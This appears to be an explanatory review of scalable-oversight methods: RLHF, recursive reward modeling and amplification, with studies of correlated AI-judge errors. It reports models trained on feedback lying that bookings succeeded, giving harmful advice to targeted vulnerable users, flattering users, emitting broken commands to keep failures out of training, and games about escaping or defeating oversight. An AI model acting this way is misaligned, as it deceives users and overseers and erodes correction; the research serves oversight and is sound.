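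Later work has suggested changing the information given to the reward model or the rater. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes that, in some cases, the reward model should be given only what the rater saw during training, so that it does not attach the rater's approval to events the rater never knew about. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback after the rater has experienced the outcome, because judgments about the past should be less uncertain than predictions and therefore harder to influence.

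### People misled by a trained model

In the best-known test with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. They tried two reward models for the story questions. The general one had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, and the task-specific one had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such stories. They rewarded the programming model based only on whether its code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

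The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code, with ten minutes for each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Correct verdicts paid more. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but the evaluators' verdicts changed a great deal:

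| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It is close to a direct test of causal independence, because under independence two equally wrong outputs should have the same chance of approval. Instead, as in the two-policy example, the evaluators' error rate depended on which policy they were judging.

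Lack of effort does not explain the difference. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But these programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The story model got better at inventing evidence and keeping its argument consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

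Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind this result and cast doubt on it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the program cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the stories at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score arguments by how plausible they sounded.

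They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer set-up but again left out the text that had been missing, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking still did not appear. So the original result seems to have depended on details of the model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

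Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They also say they deliberately withheld the stories from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long text either.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so its finding still stands that people who had the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers from the trained model. But we can no longer infer that a well-built RLHF system would produce the same effect. Both sides' results fit a narrower conclusion. Honest improvement may be the easiest way to a higher score when the source of reward can check the work, but persuasion may be all that is left to learn when it cannot. The drug-trial reviewer, who never sees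 most of the patient records, is somewhere between these two cases.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern independently of this experiment. RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's responses that received the evaluator's highest possible rating, to more than 80%. In a marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

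### Users as raters

A user's thumbs-up is free to collect and comes from someone who has just been talking to the AI. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers train on this feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones, then used the updated model in the next round.

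In one set-up, the AI tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The AI learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt the trip was a good idea. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded it for supporting those temptations. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users to give in to them. Conversations were only one or two turns long, so the harmful behavior did not require the AI to plan far ahead.

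The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognize this minority from clues about their character and gave harmful advice almost only to them. The change would barely have shown in an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity found no difference from the original model.

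Their countermeasures only partly worked. They used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less able to detect. Adding ordinary safety data, even at up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

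The experiment used no real users, and the researchers wrote the vulnerabilities into the simulation. It therefore shows what training can do with vulnerable users, but says nothing about how common they are. Reports from real products describe milder effects:

- *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimized version, because affectionate goodbyes had attracted such reactions in the past.
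- *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about a chatbot in production, found that users tended to give a thumbs-up to final answers but not to early clarifying questions, and often did so at the end of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries. Its developers decided that models of these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.
- Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes a coding model trained on live interactions. Its developers had been discarding attempts with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits.

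The clarifying questions show how a signal can fail to track quality. One product's signal penalized them and the other's encouraged them, regardless of whether they were useful. The broken commands kept the failure out of the training record altogether, so they did not involve persuading anybody.

Some developers see live feedback as safer than a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommendation system, argues that user feedback directly reflects users' preferences and so reduces the reward hacking that a reward model allows. In its live test, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. Removing the reward model can therefore improve the metric a company tracks, but watch time would also have gone up if the system had changed what users wanted to watch.

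### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

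OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout finished on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

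The case does not show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because several things changed at once. Its clearest lesson is that the test with users was open to the same influence as the new reward, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on it. The testers who noticed something wrong were judging the model's behavior more against a written standard than by their own satisfaction with the conversation.

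### Labels from other models' outputs

A defender of reward modeling can reply that many of these routes require raters to see the policy's own work, which is avoidable. A developer can fit a reward model to existing comparisons between other models' answers, then use it to train a new policy without showing raters any of that policy's output. The labels are older than the policy, so it cannot have influenced them.

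This protects the people involved, because the policy cannot change their standards, tire them out, or identify which of them are gullible. Williams and colleagues add that even paid raters who do judge the policy's outputs are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about them. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

The stored labels already reflect those general tricks. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of a dataset Anthropic collected, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. A reward model fitted to such data will tend to reward agreement, and a policy can discover this by trial and error without any contact with a rater. In the formula above, δ has become part of the score. Causal independence requires a rule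 that stays fixed and treats equally good outputs alike, but old labels guarantee only that the rule stays fixed.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues comes close to testing whether stored labels prevent a policy from learning to persuade, because their general reward model had learned from votes on other models' answers. After training, approval of wrong answers still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% among people hired separately for the evaluation. But Chandna and colleagues repaired this set-up, and with the full stories available the policy learned to answer correctly instead. A policy can therefore learn to persuade even when the labels are stored, but it does not always do so. The evidence comes from small models on one reading task, and nobody has repeated the human evaluation with the repaired version.

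The protection also lasts only until the developer collects new labels. As the policy moves away from the outputs that raters originally saw, the frozen reward model becomes easier to exploit, and developers usually respond by having people compare the new policy's outputs. The policy then again influences the labels that will train it.

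## Recursive reward modeling: an earlier AI helps the rater

Recursive reward modeling uses the same loop as ordinary reward modeling, except that an AI the developer has already trained helps the human rater.

### One agent helps to judge the next

In Leike and colleagues' scheme, the user trains the first agent, A(1), by ordinary reward modeling on a task simple enough to judge unaided. At each later step k, A(k−1) helps the user evaluate A(k)'s work, and the user's assisted judgments train A(k)'s reward model. A(k−1) might provide background information, summarize a large amount of data, interpret A(k)'s internal workings, or answer a smaller question.

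One example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. To evaluate the paper, the user trains another agent to review whether the experiments were sound, whether the results are new and interesting, and whether the text reports them accurately. The reviewing task has to be simpler and narrower than the original task, or the recursion will never reach a task that a person can judge alone. The method therefore relies heavily on the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it.

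At the drug company, the first agent might recompute one survival curve from the patient records, a result the reviewer can check with ordinary software. It would then help the reviewer train a second agent to audit the whole statistical analysis of a trial. The second agent would help train a third, which writes the reports.

The user does a smaller share of the evaluation at each level. Leike and colleagues expect the user's contribution to become more abstract, with automated systems filling in the details once the user trusts them. They compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams.

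### The assumption moves to the assistant

Recursive reward modeling uses an AI assistant to influence the user's judgment, since an assistant that never changed a verdict would be useless. That judgment can still be causally independent of A(k), the agent under evaluation, but only if the assistant reports accurately on A(k)'s work however persuasively A(k) writes. The method therefore needs a trustworthy assistant whose mistakes do not coincide with those of A(k).

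An assistant can be untrustworthy without any hidden goal. It learned to review from a user's judgments of its reviews, so training may have rewarded it for persuasion too. If users preferred reviews that sounded thorough, it will have learned to sound thorough. A(k) can also earn reward by misleading the assistant instead of the user. That may be easier, since Yun and colleagues found that spin in trial abstracts affected language models more than it affected clinicians.

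The assistant can also affect what the user looks at. The user has to divide the evaluation into parts, pass some of them to the assistant, and combine the results. Leike and colleagues warn that if the division omits some aspect of the work, the new agent might optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose the division and another criticize it for omissions. This could catch things a tired reviewer would forget, but an aspect that occurs to neither the agents nor the user will still go unevaluated.

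The reviewer relies on the assistant most for the flaws it doesn't mention, because those are the hardest to check. If the assistant points out that a conclusion omits the death rates, the reviewer can look them up in a minute, but a report that it found no problems gives the reviewer nothing specific to check.

### Flaws that get past both reviewers

Suppose a set of trial reports contains 100 flaws. The reviewer would miss 40 of them alone and the assistant misses 20, but the reviewer recognizes any flaw that the assistant points out. The number that get past both depends on how their mistakes overlap:

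| Situation | Flaws that get past both |
|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 8 |
| The reviewer also misses every flaw the assistant misses | 20 |
| The reviewer simply accepts the assistant's verdict | 20 |

If their errors are independent, the reviewer and the assistant both miss 40% of 20%, or 8%, of the flaws. If the reviewer also misses everything the assistant misses, the reviewer's own checking adds nothing. The assistant still halves the number of missed flaws, from 40 to 20, but the company could get the same result without the reviewer. The same happens when a reviewer relies too much on the AI's advice, even if their own errors would have been independent.

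For partly overlapping errors, the chance that both miss a flaw is

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. At a correlation of 0.3, about 14 flaws get past both. The overlap is complete at about 0.61, the highest correlation possible with these miss rates, so the reviewer can become redundant at a correlation well below one.

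The assistant's miss rate also depends on who wrote the report. It might miss 20% of flaws in reports by a variety of authors but 60% of those in reports by a copy of itself, because whatever led the author to make a mistake also leads the assistant to accept it. The assistant and the reviewer would then both miss 24 flaws, even if their errors were independent. Training can make this worse, because reports lose reward when either of them catches a flaw, so the flaws that remain are increasingly those that both miss.

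Leike and colleagues nevertheless let the agents share parameters or even be copies of one agent in different roles. They also suggest that training all the agents together might work better in practice than training them one after another, because each agent would then train on the right kind of input.

A copy may still help the rater, because finding flaws is a different task from writing a report, and the copy may recognize a flaw that it would have produced itself. Some of the models that Yun and colleagues tested were good at spotting spin when asked directly, although the spin still affected their ratings. How far a copy's errors overlap with the original's has to be tested, and may depend on how the developer asks for the review.

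### How similar are different models' mistakes?

The highest correlations come from asking one model the same question repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) did this with AI judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult comparisons between two answers. The correlation between a judge's errors across repeats was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

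Averaging n votes with correlation ρ gives about as much information as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Five votes at a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes, and five at 0.7 to about 1.3. Yang and colleagues found that predictions assuming independent errors missed the actual accuracy of these juries on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Predictions using the measured correlation missed by 0.8 points. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict.

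These correlations should not be applied directly to recursive reward modeling. An agent that writes a report and a copy that reviews it receive different prompts and do different tasks, so their errors could overlap much less.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared different models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Accurate models inevitably agree on some questions. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond what chance would produce, and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

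Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. The researchers compared only models from different developers, so copying within one company does not explain the trend. If the trend continues, using a competitor's model as the assistant will offer less protection as models improve.

They also had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, this correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

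Differences between models can be useful in training too. In the same paper, when a small model labeled data for a larger one, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less alike. All these results are correlations from tasks with known answers, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier. To show that similarity causes the bias, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

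Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the models' bias toward their own work and could increase it. An assistant with this bias might approve a report by a copy of itself because of the same qualities that led the copy to write it that way.

Models can also miss the same flaws because they lack the same skills. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D render by GPT-5.5. A judge could detect it by opening the project and inspecting the geometry, but an AI that cannot reliably use the software will not do this.

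*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake much like those the reviewer in the research-paper example is supposed to catch. In a test of AI on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A copy of GPT-6 Astra might notice the problem if asked to check the set-up, but it might also be convinced that the failures reflected the models' abilities.

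### AI-written critiques

An assistant can help a reviewer by writing a critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) was an early study of this approach. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a peer-review pilot at the AI conference AAAI-26 that used AI-written reviews and a language model to critique review quality.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original ratings at ICLR, a machine learning conference, were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The area chair in the trial, who made the overall recommendation, chose rejection, which was also the original decision.

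The narrower range might reflect anchoring, in which a suggestion people see first influences their later judgment. The paper warns about this risk. But the critique might also have drawn all the raters' attention to the same real weaknesses. One paper and four raters are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Under either explanation, a shared critique can make reviewers' errors more alike. A company might hire several reviewers so that one catches what another misses. If they all start from the same assistant's critique, the company loses some of that benefit.

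A similar problem arises with Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which people write and rate notes that add context to posts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes letting language models write notes while people continue to rate them. AI tools would help raters check claims, so that they don't approve a note just because it sounds persuasive. The paper acknowledges that these tools could make the same errors as the AI writers. It suggests an adversarial process to expose flaws and fabricated evidence, but that process can only expose what the AI critic can find.

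### The comparison with mathematical induction

Leike and colleagues suggest an argument similar to proof by induction for a series of agents. The user can make sure that the first agent, A(1), behaves as intended by judging it directly. If A(k−1) behaves as intended, its help should allow the user to train A(k) to do so too.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" makes this argument conditional on reward modeling producing agents that behave as intended and on errors not accumulating without limit. It leaves open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next.

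Without a bound, the argument fails. An agent will behave only approximately as intended, so we need to know how much of its error reaches the next agent. A simple model is

e(k) = b + c × e(k−1)

Here e(k) is the error rate of agent k, b is the new error added at each step, and c is how strongly the assistant's error carries over. Suppose the first agent has an error rate of 2% and b is also 2%. If c is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%. If c is 1, it reaches 20% at the tenth agent. If c is 1.5, it reaches about 26% at the fifth.

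Leike and colleagues suggest reducing errors by using several agents together or by training agents to look for mistakes. In this model, both would lower c, but by less if the agents shared blind spots, because the extra checks would miss many of the same flaws.

Induction also requires A(k−1) to be sound before it helps train A(k). If the two are copies that share parameters and train together, there is no earlier agent already known to be sound. A designer could try to order the tasks instead, starting with those a person can judge alone, but would then have to show that training the model on harder tasks does not make it worse at the easier ones.

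Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They model each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI that tries to defeat oversight. If the overseer wins, the stronger AI becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

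The model uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win ten games out of eleven. Consider an overseer that has this advantage against an AI of equal general ability, and a final AI that is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. If skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability, the formula gives these chances of success:

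| Number of steps | Overseer starts with the advantage | Overseer has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | Less than 0.1% |

Dividing the task into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail, so it helps only if the overseer is already good enough at the game.

Engels and colleagues fitted their model to four games played by language models. For a final AI 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the estimated rates of successful oversight were 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% for finding hidden malicious behavior in code, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

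These estimates are speculative. The researchers prompted models to play the adversary, tested single steps, and calculated the results for longer chains. They also note that dependence between steps could compound or reduce errors. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed about 60% of the time if their failures are independent, but 95% of the time if the failures always happen together. Correlated errors are therefore bad when a second reviewer is supposed to catch what the first one missed, but they can help when every step has to succeed.

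### Combining evidence that shares a mistake

Even if each piece of help is mostly reliable, the user still has to combine the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues consider AI agents that write ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal). If each paper has an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if half of each paper's risk comes from an assumption that all ten share, that chance rises to about one in ten.

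The papers might share an assumption because the agents have the same weights and training data or use the same research methods. Human reviewers can add their own biases. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal the shared assumption, because a group of papers can be dependent even if no two are correlated. Asking an AI to select the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the user would have to trust the AI's selection.

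Bowkis and colleagues conclude that recursive reward modeling may not work for overall safety assessments, because it has no good method for combining correlated evidence. Their argument concerns a future use of AI, and they do not test it experimentally. A drug-trial reviewer could have the same problem on a smaller scale. An assistant might find no problems with the dosage, the dropouts or the survival analysis, and the reviewer might count these as three separate reasons to approve the report. If the assistant misread one column of the patient records, all three findings could be wrong.

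## Amplification: the human's answer is built from the AI's answers

In amplification, the model being trained is also the person's assistant. The person's answer draws on the model's answers, so their judgment depends on the AI by design.

### One round of training

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call the person H and the model X, and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team made up of H and several copies of X. Suppose the drug company wants to know whether a new treatment worked better than the old one. Four processes run in parallel:

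1. H picks a subquestion, such as how many patients dropped out of each group, and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. The system records every step.
2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and what H concludes.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with copies of X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give the team's answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

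H′ saves human effort because it only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers. At the start, X answers at random, so H can answer only what a person could answer alone. Once X has learned to copy those simple answers, H can use X to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. H gradually changes from an expert into a coordinator. The method keeps working as long as H and the copies of X together do at least a little better than a single copy of X.

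The method has no outside measure of a good answer. The goal is implicit in how H combines the subanswers, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. In the drug trial, H has to decide how much a favorable secondary result counts against a higher death rate, and X is supposed to learn this from H while it learns to analyze trials. If X's answers slowly changed how H weighs the two, the method would have no independent standard for detecting the change.

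In Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's procedure, the human's answers depend on the AI's by design. H′, which learns to predict the human H, has to keep learning throughout training because H is responding to subanswers from a model that keeps changing.

### Copying an answer or winning approval for one

X can therefore influence H, but whether training rewards it for doing so depends on how X learns from the team.

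In the 2018 experiments, X learned by imitation. This training compares X's answer with one the team produces without seeing X's attempt, so the attempt cannot persuade anybody. Other copies of X affect the team through their subanswers, but training does not reward them for that. A copy that reports the number of dropouts learns to match the number the team would give, and is not rewarded if its number makes H's final conclusion more favorable.

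We can see this in the formula for the training error. If the answers are numbers, the error is (x − a)², where x is X's answer and a is the team's. Both depend on X's parameters θ, so the full derivative is

2(x − a)(dx/dθ − da/dθ)

Imitation learning treats the team's answer a as a fixed label and leaves out da/dθ, the change in a as X's parameters θ change. If training included that term, it would also reward X for moving the team's answer towards X's own prediction.

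Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this version imitative amplification. Hubinger notes that a model that chose its answers for their later consequences might give H simpler and less useful help, because that would make H easier to predict. The protection therefore holds only if the model just tries to match the current answer.

The alternative is to train X to get high ratings from the team. Suppose the team, when it writes its own answer, concludes "no clear difference" nine times out of ten and "at least as effective" one time out of ten, because the subanswers occasionally mislead H. A perfect imitator would give the same mixture, so it would make this mistake only one time in ten. But if the team approves 60% of answers of the first kind and 70% of the second, X will learn from the ratings to write "at least as effective" every time.

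Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suspect that many important applications would use the version that trains X with a reward function learned from the amplified human. H and the copies of X together should be harder to fool than H alone, although the copies may share X's blind spots.

In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano says that building an AI to copy its user is more sensible than it first appears, but "ultimately seriously flawed". He later said he mostly had in mind an AI that copies an amplified human. The problem with imitation is that, after enough rounds, the team may be able to do things that X cannot copy accurately, and the closest copy may be a poor answer. For example, X might reproduce nearly every line of a survival analysis and get the decisive one wrong. X can learn from a reward which differences matter.

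Ought, a research organization that tested these ideas, similarly shifted from having people build answers out of smaller parts to having them evaluate answers that way, which suits reinforcement learning better than imitation.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation against six published arguments, including one by Christiano, that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Their defense does not cover a model trained for an amplified human's approval, and it does not rule out ordinary errors, which an imitator can copy from the people it imitates.

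### How a small bias grows

If X copied the team perfectly, repeated amplification would approach what Christiano calls HCH, a huge tree of humans consulting one another. Hubinger notes that the safety of this tree depends heavily on which humans are in it and how they answer. If the AI has misled H, imitation does not correct the mistake, because X copies H's judgment and passes it back to H in the next round.

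Suppose H estimates a treatment's benefit by giving weight w to X's estimate and weight 1 − w to an accurate reading of their own. In every round, the way the subanswers are worded pushes the combined estimate up by d. X then copies the result exactly. If b(n) is the bias after n rounds,

b(n + 1) = w × b(n) + d

The bias stops growing when b = wb + d, which gives b = d / (1 − w).

| Weight on X's answer | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Lasting bias |
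|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | d | 1.9d | 2.0d | 2d |
| 0.9 | d | 4.1d | 6.5d | 10d |

If d is 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, the lasting bias is 0.2 points when H gives X's answer half the weight, and 1 point when H gives it nine tenths. If H relied on X completely, the bias would grow by d every round without limit. The equation has the same form as the one for errors passed along a chain of agents, but here w measures H's reliance on X, which tends to increase as H becomes a coordinator.

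The training error would not reveal the bias once it has settled, because X's answer then matches the team's exactly and the error is zero, even though both answers are too high. Comparing one round with the next would not help much either, because no round adds more than d. If the company then fixed the wording that caused the bias, the bias would shrink by only a tenth per round at w = 0.9 and take about seven rounds to halve.

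This model assumes that every round pushes in the same direction. Mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel, and H could lower w by checking more facts against the patient records.

### A program in place of the human

The 2018 experiments could not detect such a bias, because H was a program. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used five tasks with known answers. In one, X received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where a given item would end up after up to 63 shuffles. To find the result of 20 shuffles, the program asked X where the item would be after ten, then where another ten would take it from there.

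X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The program had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The experiments show that a model can learn from a target that changes along with it. Some error passed from one level to the next. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions at the level below, because the team needed several subanswers to all be correct.

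This H was in an unusually good position. A confident tone could not affect it. When it needed a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, it got the correct answer directly rather than from X. It could also check some of X's suggestions. When looking for the shortest route through a network, it tested whether the next point X suggested was connected to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it was not.

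Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei say that the experiments don't show whether humans can break down interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also don't show how easily the AI's answers would mislead a person doing so.

### Random failures and attacks

In a series of posts, Christiano divides human failures into two separate problems, one of which is random failure. If an answer depends on ten subanswers and each has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one of them is. Amplification can therefore make a system more capable but less reliable.

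He calls the remedy *reliability amplification*. Three copies discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing, two or more will fail about 0.03% of the time. When just one fails, the result depends on whether the other two recognize its proposal as bad. The failure rate falls from 1% to 0.03% if they always do, and stays at 1% if they can't tell good proposals from bad ones.

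The vote also requires copies of roughly equal ability, since a much smarter bad copy could propose something whose flaws the others would not foresee. Voting also takes time that the copies could have spent on the question.

Voting does not help when the input causes the failure. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group. If ten copies saw it, all ten would become saboteurs. He calls such a message or series of messages an attack. *Security amplification* is his term for the problem of combining people or models into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

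Christiano starts from the premise that human judgment will behave surprisingly badly on some inputs, because of trickery, threats or flaws in the software that collects it. He expects that aggressive training for human approval would find these inputs, and that a model trained to imitate humans would inherit the same weaknesses. He assumes that the overseer can be corrupted and tries to control what the overseer sees, whereas reward modeling treats the rater as a fixed source of labels.

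Christiano says that security amplification, even if it worked, would not directly protect an overseer from the agent it is training. To train that agent safely, the overseer also has to know enough about what the agent is doing, which he treats as a separate problem.

### Small messages

Christiano's proposal for security amplification is *meta-execution*, in which no copy has to look at the whole input. Each copy sees a short message with labels that stand for other material. A copy checking a trial report might see "Does [conclusion] follow from [result A] and [result B]?" It can open a label, ask another copy about it, or reply. Nobody reads the report from beginning to end, so its tone and the order of its results are less likely to influence anyone.

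To say when a message is simple enough, Christiano suggests measuring a question's complexity as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Here μ(Q) is the probability that a person asked to pick a question at random would produce Q, either directly or by picking a larger question and then one of its parts. Splitting a question should usually produce simpler ones. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come up while someone investigates either the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the smallest questions the group needs, the group can break larger questions down until every piece is safe.

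People could test this to some extent. Christiano calculates that ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds could try about two million a year. He thinks that by concentrating on suspicious questions, they could find out whether a set of 100 million random ones contains an attack. He feels fairly safe relying on a set of that size and unsafe with one of 10³⁰, but does not know at what size in between attacks would start to appear.

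In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders calculates that those numbers correspond to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a grayscale image. He calls a person restricted in this way a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read as much as time allows, perhaps for a whole day, but one corrupted copy could then pass the attack on to others.

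A low-bandwidth overseer has so few possible inputs that a company could record the person's response to each one in advance and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts such a table could solve a task, even if the system consulted it very many times, should also doubt that the overseer could.

Short messages can still be harmful. The four-word phrase "at least as effective" would easily fit within the limit. Meta-execution would have to make it less misleading by separating it from the rest of the report and having someone check the numbers behind it.

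Christiano also considers an argument that is wrong but convincing at every level. A person finds it convincing, then examines the steps by which it convinced them and finds those convincing too, and so on. More rounds of amplification would not expose it. He has trouble imagining a plausible example and is unsure whether to call such an argument an attack, because the person would endorse every reason for believing it.

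### Wei Dai's objections

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that people cannot break some of their abilities down into parts. A translator may know how to translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and can use that knowledge only by reading the whole sentence. Christiano accepts this in *Universality and security amplification*, saying that translation quality would fall and that after enough rounds the system might no longer know French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hopes that enough copies of this "impoverished overseer" could still become very capable by learning to use outside sources, including human experts.

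Dai replied that the same could happen to the ability to be helpful. To understand a request, a person notices ambiguities and draws on a lot of knowledge about what other people want, much of which they cannot put into words. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally without realizing it. Consulting outside experts raises the original problem again, because showing them large pieces may corrupt their judgment, which the AI would then learn from. Small pieces would avoid this but lose the knowledge the experts were consulted for.

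Christiano answered that the system does not have to understand everything about its user. In Dai's example, an AI told to make money hacks into a bank without knowing that its user would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence that is easy to avoid. He is more concerned about an AI that hides the hack *because* the user would object. He thinks this failure is easier to rule out, since the AI would have to actively evade correction.

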